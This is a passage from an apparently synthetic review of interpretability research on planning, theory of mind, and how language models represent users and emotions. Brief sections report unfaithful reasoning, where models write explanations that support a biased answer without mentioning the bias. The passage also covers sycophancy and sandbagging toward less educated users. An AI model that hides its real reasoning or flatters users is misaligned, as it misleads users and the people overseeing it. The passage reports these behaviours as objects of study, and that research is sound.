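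The same ability was weaker in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. Recall of "la" never exceeded 60%, few noun features were active, and changing them had little effect. Qwen3 is better at Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen took the noun features from one Chinese sentence and injected them into another. They tried only ten sentences, and in the best case the model switched to the matching measure word 52% of the time.

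These skills don't seem to share one planning mechanism. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme into the second line contribute little to question answering. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common patterns where planning reduces the training loss most. An article before a noun is one of the most common patterns in English.

### How often a small model plans its code

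Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, tried to measure how often a model plans without deciding in advance how far ahead to look. They studied Gemma 2 2B on short programming exercises, using SAE features and two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the feature's direction, read through the logit lens, promotes a token that appears later in the output.
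- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

They count a feature as planning if it meets both criteria. If the feature promotes the later token but affects it only when the model is about to write that token, they count the feature as improvisation.

A 100-token prompt in a model with 26 layers and about 16,000 features per layer has more than 40 million combinations of layer, feature and token to test. The researchers kept only the 20,000 to 30,000 that did most to explain the next token, grouped those that promoted the same later token, and tested each group as a whole.

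They applied this to 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. They could not classify the other 36. In some of these, the later token was already in the prompt, so the model may have been copying it. In others, steering produced nonsense, which could mean that it had removed a plan or merely that it had broken the model. They therefore found planning in 54% of the exercises they could classify, but only 22% of all 60.

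In one of the clearer examples, the model writes a function that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number. It starts by sorting the digits with "digits.sort()". Before it writes "digits", a feature in layer 17 already promotes "sort", so the plan spans only a few tokens. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list, and failed the exercise.

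Another example, a function to find the n-th tetrahedral number, is less convincing. The model used the correct formula, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. Nainani and colleagues trace its plan to write the "2" to a feature in the first layer at the word "find" in the instructions. Suppressing the feature made the model write a different, incorrect function. But "find" comes before "tetrahedral number" in the instructions, and a transformer's features at a word can't depend on later words. The feature therefore can't contain information about which number to compute, so it can't be a plan for this formula. Suppressing it is probably more like editing the question than removing a plan.

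Both examples also depend on removing a feature, which can alter a program for many reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers injected a plan for a different method and the model then wrote a working program that used it. A result from the base model, before instruction tuning, comes closer to this. On the tetrahedral exercise, the base model had features for the correct "2", but it also had features for a minus sign, and these led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula, which random damage would rarely cause.

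The base model solved all 11 exercises on which the instruction-tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The repaired formula supports this, but the success rates are weaker evidence because the researchers had selected exercises that the instruction-tuned model could solve, so it was bound to score 100%, and the planned exercises may be harder.

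The same model improvised when given the line about the carrot from Anthropic's rhyming experiment, answering "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features that promote "habit" mattered only when the model reached the last word, and other features in the graph responded to the sound or to words like "must". This is only one poem, but the result agrees with Jacopin's results for models of this size.

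### Predicting whole answers and paragraphs

In all these experiments, researchers knew which later token to look for. A plan for a whole answer may not involve a specific token. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction for a broader action, such as refusing a request, and tracing what activates it. So far, most research on longer spans of text has used probes.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small nonlinear probes on the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes had to predict a property of the finished response:

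- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether an answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether the model would be right to agree or disagree with a statement

The main experiments used eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in the instruction-tuned models and less strongly in the base models. The probes also beat guessing on the other four properties. They still worked, though less accurately, on a second set of questions of the same kind. In a separate test on models with up to 72 billion parameters, the probes did better on the larger models within each family.

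Dong and colleagues call this response planning. But many of these properties are partly predictable from the prompt. A reader can guess that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" will get a longer answer than "What is the capital of Peru?", and a hard maths problem usually takes more steps than an easy one. A probe could therefore beat random guesses just by recognising the type of question. A better comparison would be with a predictor that sees only the text of the prompt.

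Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story test and added an intervention. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict which animal the model would choose. On Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6–0.7 in almost every layer. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. They then replaced the activations in every layer at the prompt's last token with those from a story that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other story's animal in less than 10% of cases and kept the original animal in more than 70%.

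This replaces everything the probe could have read at that position. It also forces the model to begin its sentence with the first word it would have written for the other story, which should make a change of animal more likely. So whatever the probe detected had little influence on the choice. Patching one position might not be enough if the model stores the animal at several, and Llama 3 8B did respond more than the other models. But Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the model prepares for the animal at all. In one output, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", almost any animal could replace the fox.

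Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a general plan, then a phase of local word choice, then increasing clarity as the model nears the answer. The fall could also come from the method, because they trained the probes on activations at the end of the prompt, and the model may represent the same property differently in the middle of a sentence. Training new probes at each position would help distinguish the two explanations.

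Nicky Pochinkov's *ParaScopes* (2025) looks for planning at paragraph breaks. It takes activations from a model that is about to start a new paragraph and inserts them into another run of the model, which then generates text showing the coming paragraph's topic. Hanna and Ameisen class this as observational evidence, like the response probes. A paragraph's topic often follows from the previous paragraph, so the activations could contain information about it just because the model has read the earlier text. If researchers replaced the activations at the break with ones for a different topic, and the model wrote a coherent paragraph on that topic, they would have evidence that the model uses the information.

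*Do Stop Me Now* (2025), a paper on cutting off boilerplate replies early, describes a method called TRAIL that estimates at each token how much text remains, using activations the model has already computed. A company can use these estimates to schedule requests, whether the model planned the length or the prompt merely made it predictable.

### Whether an answer comes before its reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before writing the reasoning that leads to it, the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached the answer. The probes in Dong and colleagues' study could partly predict which option a model would choose after its explanation. But the questions were short tests of common sense, such as where someone should go to find people, and a model can answer many of these immediately. The explanations were also often a single sentence. The result is therefore weak evidence about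 a reasoning model that writes several pages before answering.

Maar and colleagues argue from models' behaviour that a model must already have an answer before it explains it, and that the answer shapes the explanation. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong option, it often writes an explanation that supports the option without mentioning the bias. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, extends this finding to newer reasoning models. The second claim is better supported than the first, because the prompt in these experiments often contains the suggested answer, and the model can refer back to it while writing the explanation instead of deciding beforehand.

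Lindsey and colleagues traced one such explanation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked for help with a calculation and suggested a result. The model worked backward from that result to an intermediate value that would produce it. This is backward planning because the target changed the earlier steps, although the user supplied the target.

A successful probe halfway through a model's reasoning is not enough to show that the model has fixed an answer of its own, because the probe may find the option that currently looks best, which later steps could still overturn. If the answer is fixed, it should stay the same when researchers replace the remaining reasoning with an argument for another option. Changing the early representation should also change both the answer and the steps that lead to it. This second test matters because *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* found that changing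 a candidate answer in the middle of the reasoning can leave the final answer unchanged.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* identifies a decision before the output. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw a series of choices between A and B that ended with A. The prompt told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad, asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch, and allowed only a one-letter answer. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad version. Both prompts named both strategies, so the model wasn't merely echoing them. When the researchers swapped the strategy directions between the prompts, the answer changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad version.

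The strategy therefore controls the choice, at least in this pair of prompts. But the model had to answer with the next token. The experiment shows an intermediate step that the model does not write out, like the spider in the question about legs. It does not show whether such a strategy would persist through a page of reasoning.

### Plans and by-products

In Wu, Morris and Levine's test of GPT-2, most of the benefit of context came from breadcrumbs, information that the model computes to predict the next token and that happens to be useful later. The plan for "an accountant" is a breadcrumb in this sense, because representing "accountant" at "is" helps the model predict the next token, "an", and so ordinary next-token training rewards it. Hanna and Ameisen count it as a plan because the noun influences the word before it. Pre-caching means storing information that doesn't help yet. Evidence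 that models rely mostly on breadcrumbs therefore doesn't count against backward planning, where the model is already using the information.

To choose a suitable first word, a model has to recognise that a maths problem is hard. Hard problems take more steps, so a probe could predict the number of steps from this information even if no later position used it. This possibility weakens the case for response planning. One test would be to train the same probes on a model that was never rewarded for helping later positions. If they predicted length just as well, next-token prediction would be enough to explain the length information in ordinary models.

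### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Games allow stricter tests because researchers can calculate which sequences of moves are good. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program whose network can propose a move without explicitly searching through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead: its own move, the opponent's reply and its next move. When they changed activations on individual squares, the squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move in some positions.

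In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner gets stuck. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned to play by trial and error, with no planning procedure built in. According to Nainani and colleagues, the network's internal state encodes the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. Bush and colleagues also intervened on the plans they found and confirmed that the plans influenced the network's actions.

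The experiments on language models have mostly found a single target, such as a noun, a rhyme or the name of a function. The chess network represents several moves in order, including a reply by its opponent. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available, and the base version of Gemma 2 2B promoted two different tokens for its formula, but neither result shows the model working out what each option would lead to. The closest counterpart to the chess network may be a 2024 study by Men and colleagues of Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, which Dong and colleagues cite as suggesting that language models consider several steps at once. The path-finding task in *Internal Planning in Language Models* is another candidate. Both tasks, though, are puzzles with known solutions, like Sokoban.

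An equivalent experiment on ordinary prose would need a plan with several steps. Suppose a model is about to write a story in which Tom distracts the guard, takes the keys and hides them in the well. Before the model writes any of Tom's actions, researchers would have to find a representation of the well in its activations and replace it with one of the attic. If the model had planned the story as a sequence, Tom should still distract the guard and take the keys, but then go upstairs and hide them in the attic.

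## Social reasoning: tracking what others believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or knows. Psychologists test it in children with stories about somebody who is wrong. In the classic version, which Samuel et al. (2023) summarise, Sally hides an object and another person moves it without her knowledge. The child has to work out where Sally now thinks it is. The same test works with Tom and the guard:

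> The guard hung the keys on a hook and went out to the yard.
> Tom moved them to a boot. Then the guard came back for his keys.

Suppose some keys are in a boot, but a guard believes they are on a hook, so he will look on the hook. A language model that predicts this might represent three facts: where the keys are, where the guard believes they are, and that his belief is false. If it represents only the first, it will predict that he looks in the boot. If it represents only the first and third, it can predict that he will be surprised, but not where he will look.

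The model might also represent none of them and just name the first place in the story. Researchers can catch this shortcut with a second story where the guard watches Tom through a window, so the right answer is the boot. Other shortcuts are harder to rule out from the answers alone.

### Probes for two points of view

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) looked for the first two facts inside Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and gave it one label for whether it was true and another for whether the main character believed it. They then trained linear probes to predict each label from each attention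 head's output at the last token.

Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than guessing on most heads, but were over 80% accurate on a group in the middle layers. The label for Noor's belief matches reality if she saw the swap and is the opposite if she didn't. If a linear probe could read only whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap, each along its own direction, it would get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. So these middle-layer heads had probably combined what happened with what Noor saw.

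Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads along the directions the probes had found. The table shows how this changed Mistral's accuracy when it had to choose which of two beliefs the character held.

| Steering direction | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
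| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes this, and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the character's belief had no effect by itself. The most effective direction represents a belief that differs from reality, but it could simply make the model favour the outdated answer whatever the character saw. That would explain the results for a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% when the character missed the change and fell from 73% to 63% when the character saw it, while the share of stories where it got both versions right only went from 37% to 38%. Even Mistral's improvement could come from the same shift towards the outdated answer in every story, if the model already distinguished the two versions but favoured the true answer too strongly.

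The directions also partly transferred to other tasks. Steering Mistral with the direction from the belief task raised its accuracy from 30% to 40% when it had to predict what a character who had missed the change would do.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues extended this work to more model families and sizes later in 2024. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that larger and instruction-tuned models represented beliefs more reliably. They also found that the representation of a character's belief changed with the wording of the prompt, even where the wording should make no difference, while the representation of reality stayed fairly stable. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found the same kind of belief information in models that process video. The decoding result has held up, but the probes don't show how a model works out a belief.

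### How a model looks up a belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, tracks what characters believe. In their example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. They then ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

The model relies on a pattern that the researchers call a lookback. It copies one label to two places. One copy, the address, is stored next to a piece of information. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token that needs the information. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the information forward. For Carla's cup, this takes four steps:

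1. In layers 20–34, the model labels each character and object by order of appearance. Bob and the bottle come first in their categories, and Carla and the cup come second.
2. By layers 33–38, these labels have reached the drinks. The activation at "coffee" now contains the address "second character, second object" and, next to it, the label "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies "second character, second object" to the last token of the prompt. This pointer matches the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
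4. The last token holds the label "second drink" until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this label as another pointer and retrieves the word "coffee".

Because the story comes before the question, the model has no information about which fact it will need. It therefore stores each one under a label that any later question can use.

The researchers used activation patching to test an odd prediction of the fourth step. They took the activation at the last token from a story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. If this activation contained the answer, patching it into the original story should produce "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently produced "beer". After layer 56, they produced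 "tea" in all 80 test cases. A general disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Another experiment tested the second step. The researchers reversed the order of the two sentences, took the activation at each drink, and patched it into the same word in the original story. The word was still "coffee", but its labels now described the first character and the first object. The answer changed to "beer", most reliably when the patch was applied in layers 33–38.

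They also swapped the labels at the characters and objects, which changed the answer only if they froze the activations at the drinks. Without the freeze, the new labels spread to both the pointer and the address, so the two still matched. The account predicts this too, and it would be hard to explain if the labels were a by-product.

### When one character can see another

Nothing so far requires theory of mind, because the same lookup would answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" But if the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", because the cup is opaque and Bob isn't described as watching Carla fill it. If we add to the story that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee".

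Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a third lookback for this. It creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom, and later tokens use a copy of that label to retrieve information about the person being watched. To test this, they took a story in which one character couldn't see the other and patched in activations from a version in which he could. Patching the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink only in layers 10–23, while patching the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. In between, neither patch worked alone, but patching both worked throughout. These results would be expected if the lookup happens between layers 24 and 31 and fails whenever the label and its copy come from different stories.

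The researchers are less sure what the model retrieves. They suspect it is the position label of the person being watched, which would let the model look up Carla's drink when the question is about Bob. They can't tell from two-character stories whether this is right.

They found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. But they had chosen the three models for their ability to do the task, and analysed only stories that the models got right. Gemma 3 27B was right on only 53% of the stories without visibility sentences and 39% of those with them. The prompt also stated the rules, including that characters have no beliefs about containers they can't observe.

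A bigger limitation is that no character in these stories holds a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it, whereas the guard believes something false. The researchers tested false beliefs with BigToM, the set of stories that includes Noor and the milk. The same kinds of information appeared at similar layers, but the directions that encoded them were significantly different. Patching experiments on one kind of story may therefore help identify which layers to monitor in another, but reading the information in those layers would require new directions.

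### One store for belief and reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies how open models with 7 and 14 billion parameters handle false beliefs. A typical prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by an unfinished sentence about either Anna's belief or the facts, which the model completes with a colour.

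The researchers used training to find a small set of directions that controls the model's answer when swapped between two prompts. At the colour word, directions trained to change the model's answer about Anna's belief also changed its answer about reality, with 87–95% of their usual effect. The model therefore seems to store the believed colour and the real colour in the same format. Steele and colleagues call this store the value slot.

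The model distinguishes belief from reality at the end of the question, through a second set of directions that the researchers call a router. When they patched in this part from a context about a different object in a different colour, the model's answer switched between the colour Anna believed the original object to be and its real colour every time. It never gave the other context's colour, as it would have if the patch carried a colour. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

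In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy between colours from the clause about Anna's belief and colours from the clause about reality. But the directions that control the answer at that word work the same way for both clauses. A researcher misled by the probe would probably have tried to edit the belief there, where the edit also changes the model's representation of reality.

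Steele and colleagues also compared beliefs stated in the text with beliefs the model must infer from what a character saw. Directions trained on one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74–97% of their usual effect in the base models. Changing which event the character saw changed the inferred belief in about 99% of cases, but adding a clause about visibility barely affected a stated belief. So the model first computes the belief from what the character saw, then stores it in the same place as a stated belief. The researchers haven't located the circuit that does the inference, although Prakash and colleagues' visibility lookback is a good candidate.

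These results all come from a few sentence templates. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the researchers' standard for reliable answers on only one of five samples of items, while the 14-billion-parameter model met it on all five.

### Whether the machinery is specifically social

Samuel et al. describe a long-running debate about whether people use a specialised mechanism for theory of mind. Researchers can ask the same question about language models. Such a mechanism should matter much more for questions about beliefs than for questions that need the same reasoning but don't involve anyone's mind.

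*How Large Language Models Encode Theory-of-Mind*, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in August 2025, examines which weights models depend on to track what others believe. In a news report on the study, *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, Petrova (2025) describes these weights as a specialised subset. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in a related preprint, *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, that disturbing such weights also impaired the models' general understanding of language and their ability to locate information in a text.

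This second result counts against specialisation. A Stevens Institute of Technology release on the journal study links the ability to rotary positional encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the match between them depends partly on how far apart they are. Every lookback relies on such matches, so disturbing them should make the model worse at tracking beliefs and at almost any other task that involves finding an earlier word. An ability can depend on very few weights even if those weights also serve many other abilities.

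*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, makes a more direct comparison. Suppose somebody photographs the keys on the hook before Tom moves them. Once he does, the photograph is out of date in the same way as the guard's belief, but it has no point of view. Sahin identified attention heads in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that track whether an earlier representation still matches the world. These heads influenced the answer for both photographs and beliefs, and a separate group of later heads retrieved the answer. This is evidence that the model represents the mismatch, which is the third fact in the guard's story, in a form that isn't specifically social.

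*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a wider range of contexts. A cup can have one colour in reality and another in a painting, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. In three models with about 3 billion parameters, directions trained to control which colour the model gives for one type of context also controlled it for the others, and belief behaved like the other types.

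One of these models was Qwen2.5-3B, which failed the visibility test in the researchers' other study because it too often gave the colour it had read last. It therefore has the shared machinery for keeping contexts apart, but can't reliably infer a belief from what somebody saw. If any part of the process is specialised for social reasoning, it is more likely to be this inference than the storage or retrieval. Researchers could test this by replacing Bob with a security camera that does or doesn't have Carla in view. If the visibility lookback works the same way for the camera, this step is probably general too.

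Two other studies give some support to a more social interpretation. *Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models, which matter for questions about what the speaker or somebody else believes. During Pythia-1B's training, the effect of disabling these heads changed in step with the model's ability to answer such questions. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic reasoning, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. But a general mechanism for tracking different versions of the world could explain both results, since it would help with beliefs and with interpreting speakers. Ruling that out would require showing that disabling the same components has little effect on questions about photographs and paintings.

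So far, the evidence favours general-purpose mechanisms, but the abilities are still real. A model that reliably uses these mechanisms to predict where a mistaken guard will look is tracking the guard's belief, even if it uses the same attention heads for other tasks.

### From short stories to social reasoning

It is less clear how reliably models do this outside the stories in these experiments. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the standard false-belief stories made models fail. In the guard's story, for example, Tom might put the keys in a glass jar on the table instead of a boot. The guard would see them as soon as he came in, but a model that had learned the usual pattern would still predict that he would look on the hook.

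GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which are no longer the newest models, have since made no errors on the visibility test in Steele and colleagues' first study. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 open-weight models and finds that larger ones respond more to what a character knows, although none fully accounts for the pattern in people's answers. But *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that even the leading models, which match people on many theory-of-mind tests, do worse after simple changes to the test format. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) lists several weaknesses of published tests, including that they may have leaked into training data.

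Some failures have little to do with theory of mind. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes a useful control question about the character who moved the object. That character knows where the object is, so a model only has to follow the story to answer correctly. If the model fails on Tom, who moved the keys, as well as on the guard, it has lost track of the keys rather than of the guard's beliefs.

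The mechanistic studies can't yet explain most of these failures because they mainly analyse cases where the model succeeds, but they do suggest where to look. Prakash and colleagues tested all three of their models on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. The models did well when no character could see any other, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct still used the same lookbacks. When the stories specified who could see whom, none of the models succeeded consistently. Storing and retrieving information seems to extend to a third character more easily than inferring what characters believe from what they see. A dinner party with eight guests, some of whom leave the room or whisper to each other, would require many more of these inferences.

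People also form beliefs from gossip, memory and guesswork. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of social stories, covers these sources and nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks, but it tests models' outputs rather than their activations. Steele and colleagues found early signs that a model reuses the same store for nested beliefs but uses a separate router, though each part of this result comes from only one model.

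A model may also answer a question about a belief correctly and then fail to act on it. It might answer that the guard thinks the keys are on the hook, then write a scene in which he walks straight to the boot. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes predicting mental states in words from behaving accordingly, and reports that models that can do the first don't always do the second. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, arguing that theory of mind requires a consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour, which ordinary benchmarks don't test.

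The second paper by Steele and colleagues offers a possible explanation for this gap. In a task with a rule for sorting objects by colour, one set of directions controlled the colour the model reported and another controlled the conclusion it drew from the colour. If beliefs work the same way, editing the directions that control an answer about the guard might leave his behaviour in the story unchanged. The task didn't involve anyone's beliefs, so this is speculation.

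Desires and intentions have received much less attention than beliefs. Zhu and colleagues come closest to studying them when they test predictions of what a character will do, because the model has to combine what Noor believes with her desire to use oat milk. But they looked only for representations of belief. The guard's belief about the hook explains where he will look for the keys, but to predict that he will look for them at all, the model also has to represent that he wants them.

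## Representations of the user, of emotions and of being tested

A chatbot's best reply often depends on unstated facts about the conversation. An eight-year-old and a nurse who ask how vaccines work need different explanations, a frightened user needs a different tone from a curious one, and a request for help with a crime may come from a researcher running a test. If a model represents such facts, those representations could influence every sentence of its reply.

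These facts also show in the wording. Children use simple words, frightened people write about danger, and test questions often come with four options labelled A to D. A probe can therefore score well by detecting only style or topic, unless researchers vary the fact and the wording separately.

### Who the user is

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of the user in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an early open chat model from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and a user of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. They added a phrase such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes to predict the attribute from the activation at the phrase's last token. On conversations held back from training,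 the probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

The added phrase prompts the model for the attribute, so these figures partly reflect what the model can infer when prompted. A second set of probes, applied at the end of the user's last message without that phrase, was still 91–96% accurate.

The researchers then steered the model with both sets of probes. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions, generated replies for two contrasting users, such as an adolescent and an older adult, and had GPT-4 match each reply to its user. Guessing would succeed about half the time. The second set was slightly worse at reading the attribute but better at changing the replies: GPT-4 succeeded on 93–100% of the questions with it, compared with 80–93% with the first set.

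Some of the changes were hard to foresee. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model normally suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights. A participant in their user study asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got an eight-day one.

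A direction that represents thrift as a topic could produce many of the same results, because GPT-4 would still match a reply full of budget tips to the poorer user. The false claim about flights, though only one example, fits a little better with a model of the user, because steering the model towards cheap travel wouldn't necessarily make it deny that more expensive travel exists.

The training conversations are another weakness, because language models playing a teenager or a rich man probably rely on stereotypes. With 19 real people, average accuracy for age, gender and education reached 78% after six turns. Across all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. One man received suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed that the model represented him as a woman. The probe's output was wrong about his gender but apparently matched the representation the model was using,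 which is what the probe should measure.

A cleaner test would use pairs of messages with the same topic and similar vocabulary but different writers, such as "I'm eight and I want a present for my grandmother" and "My grandson is eight and he wants a present for me". A probe for the user's age should separate the two messages, whereas a probe for childish topics would not. Steering can be tested in a similar way. If steering towards low status also changes the flights the model suggests for the user's wealthy boss, the direction probably represents money in general.

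Later work makes any probe applied to a user's message harder to interpret. *Verbalizable Representations* compares the base and post-trained versions of a Claude model on a message from a user who has taken Tylenol and reports that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model is still reading the message, its J-lens readout includes "unsafe" and "WARNING" if the dose is 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, and "safe" if it is 1,000 mg. The base model's readout contains words like "pain" and "feels" at both doses. Similarly, across nine prompts that mention a recent death in passing, "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the base model before the reply began.

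Post-training therefore seems to make the model use positions in the user's message to prepare the Assistant's reaction. A probe at the end of that message could be detecting either that the user is a child or that the reply should use simple words. Steering along either direction would simplify the reply. To tell which one the probe detects, researchers could ask the steered model to guess the user's age, or to write a technical document that the user will pass on to an expert.

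### Whether sycophancy depends on the user's views

Chen and colleagues argue for showing people how a chatbot models them, partly because of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (giving worse answers to users who seem less educated). But their probes cover users' demographics, not their opinions, so the results don't show that a model represents a user's view and adjusts its answer to match.

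A sycophantic answer could arise in at least three ways. The model might represent the user's beliefs, as other models represent a story character's beliefs, and choose an answer that agrees with them. It might have a general tendency to agree, which would be a trait of the Assistant. Or it might just repeat an answer from the prompt.

Repetition is the easiest explanation to rule out. If a user writes, "My brother thinks the bridge opened in 1932, and I've told him he's wrong," a model that repeats what it has read will tend to answer 1932, while a sycophantic one will avoid that answer. To separate the other two explanations, researchers could keep the text the same and replace the model's representation of the user's view with its opposite. If the model relies on that representation, its answer should switch to the opposite side. Reducing a general tendency to agree should instead make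 the model less likely to side with the user, whatever the user's view.

Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated backward from a result suggested by a user. This doesn't show whether the model represented the number as something the user believed, because it may have represented it only as a target.

### Building an emotion vector

The evidence is more complete for emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experience each one. They then ran the stories through the model and used its activations to extract a direction for each emotion.

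van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, reconstructed the method for two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They had the models write nine stories per emotion without naming the emotion, and averaged the activations over all tokens to get a vector u for each. This average also contains whatever stories in general have in common. To remove it, they ran 40 neutral stories through the model, found the perpendicular directions p₁ to p_K that accounted for half of the variation between them, and subtracted those components:

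v = u − Σₖ (u · pₖ)pₖ

This is the formula for ablation, applied to several directions at once.

The vectors form a pattern familiar to psychologists, who often describe emotions by their pleasantness and arousal. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The second most important direction correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or level of agitation. In the open models, the correlation for pleasantness peaked at 0.76 and 0.83, so this axis isn't unique to Claude.

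The correlation for arousal depended on which model had written the stories. It never exceeded 0.21 in either model with Apertus's stories, but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with Gemma's. van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories contain more cues to arousal. An emotion vector therefore partly captures how a particular model writes about emotion. They didn't steer with their vectors, so the study shows only decoding, not whether the vectors affect the models' output.

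Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether their vectors responded only to surface cues. They wrote messages from users who had taken Tylenol and wanted advice, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active. A vector that tracked only frightened language should not respond to a change in a number, though one that tracked danger as a topic could.

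### Whose emotion it is, and how long it lasts

An active "afraid" vector doesn't identify who is afraid. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the same directions represent the emotions of the user, a story character and the Assistant. In dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate directions for the current speaker's emotions and the other party's. The model reuses these directions whoever is speaking, so they distinguish speaker from listener but not user from Assistant.

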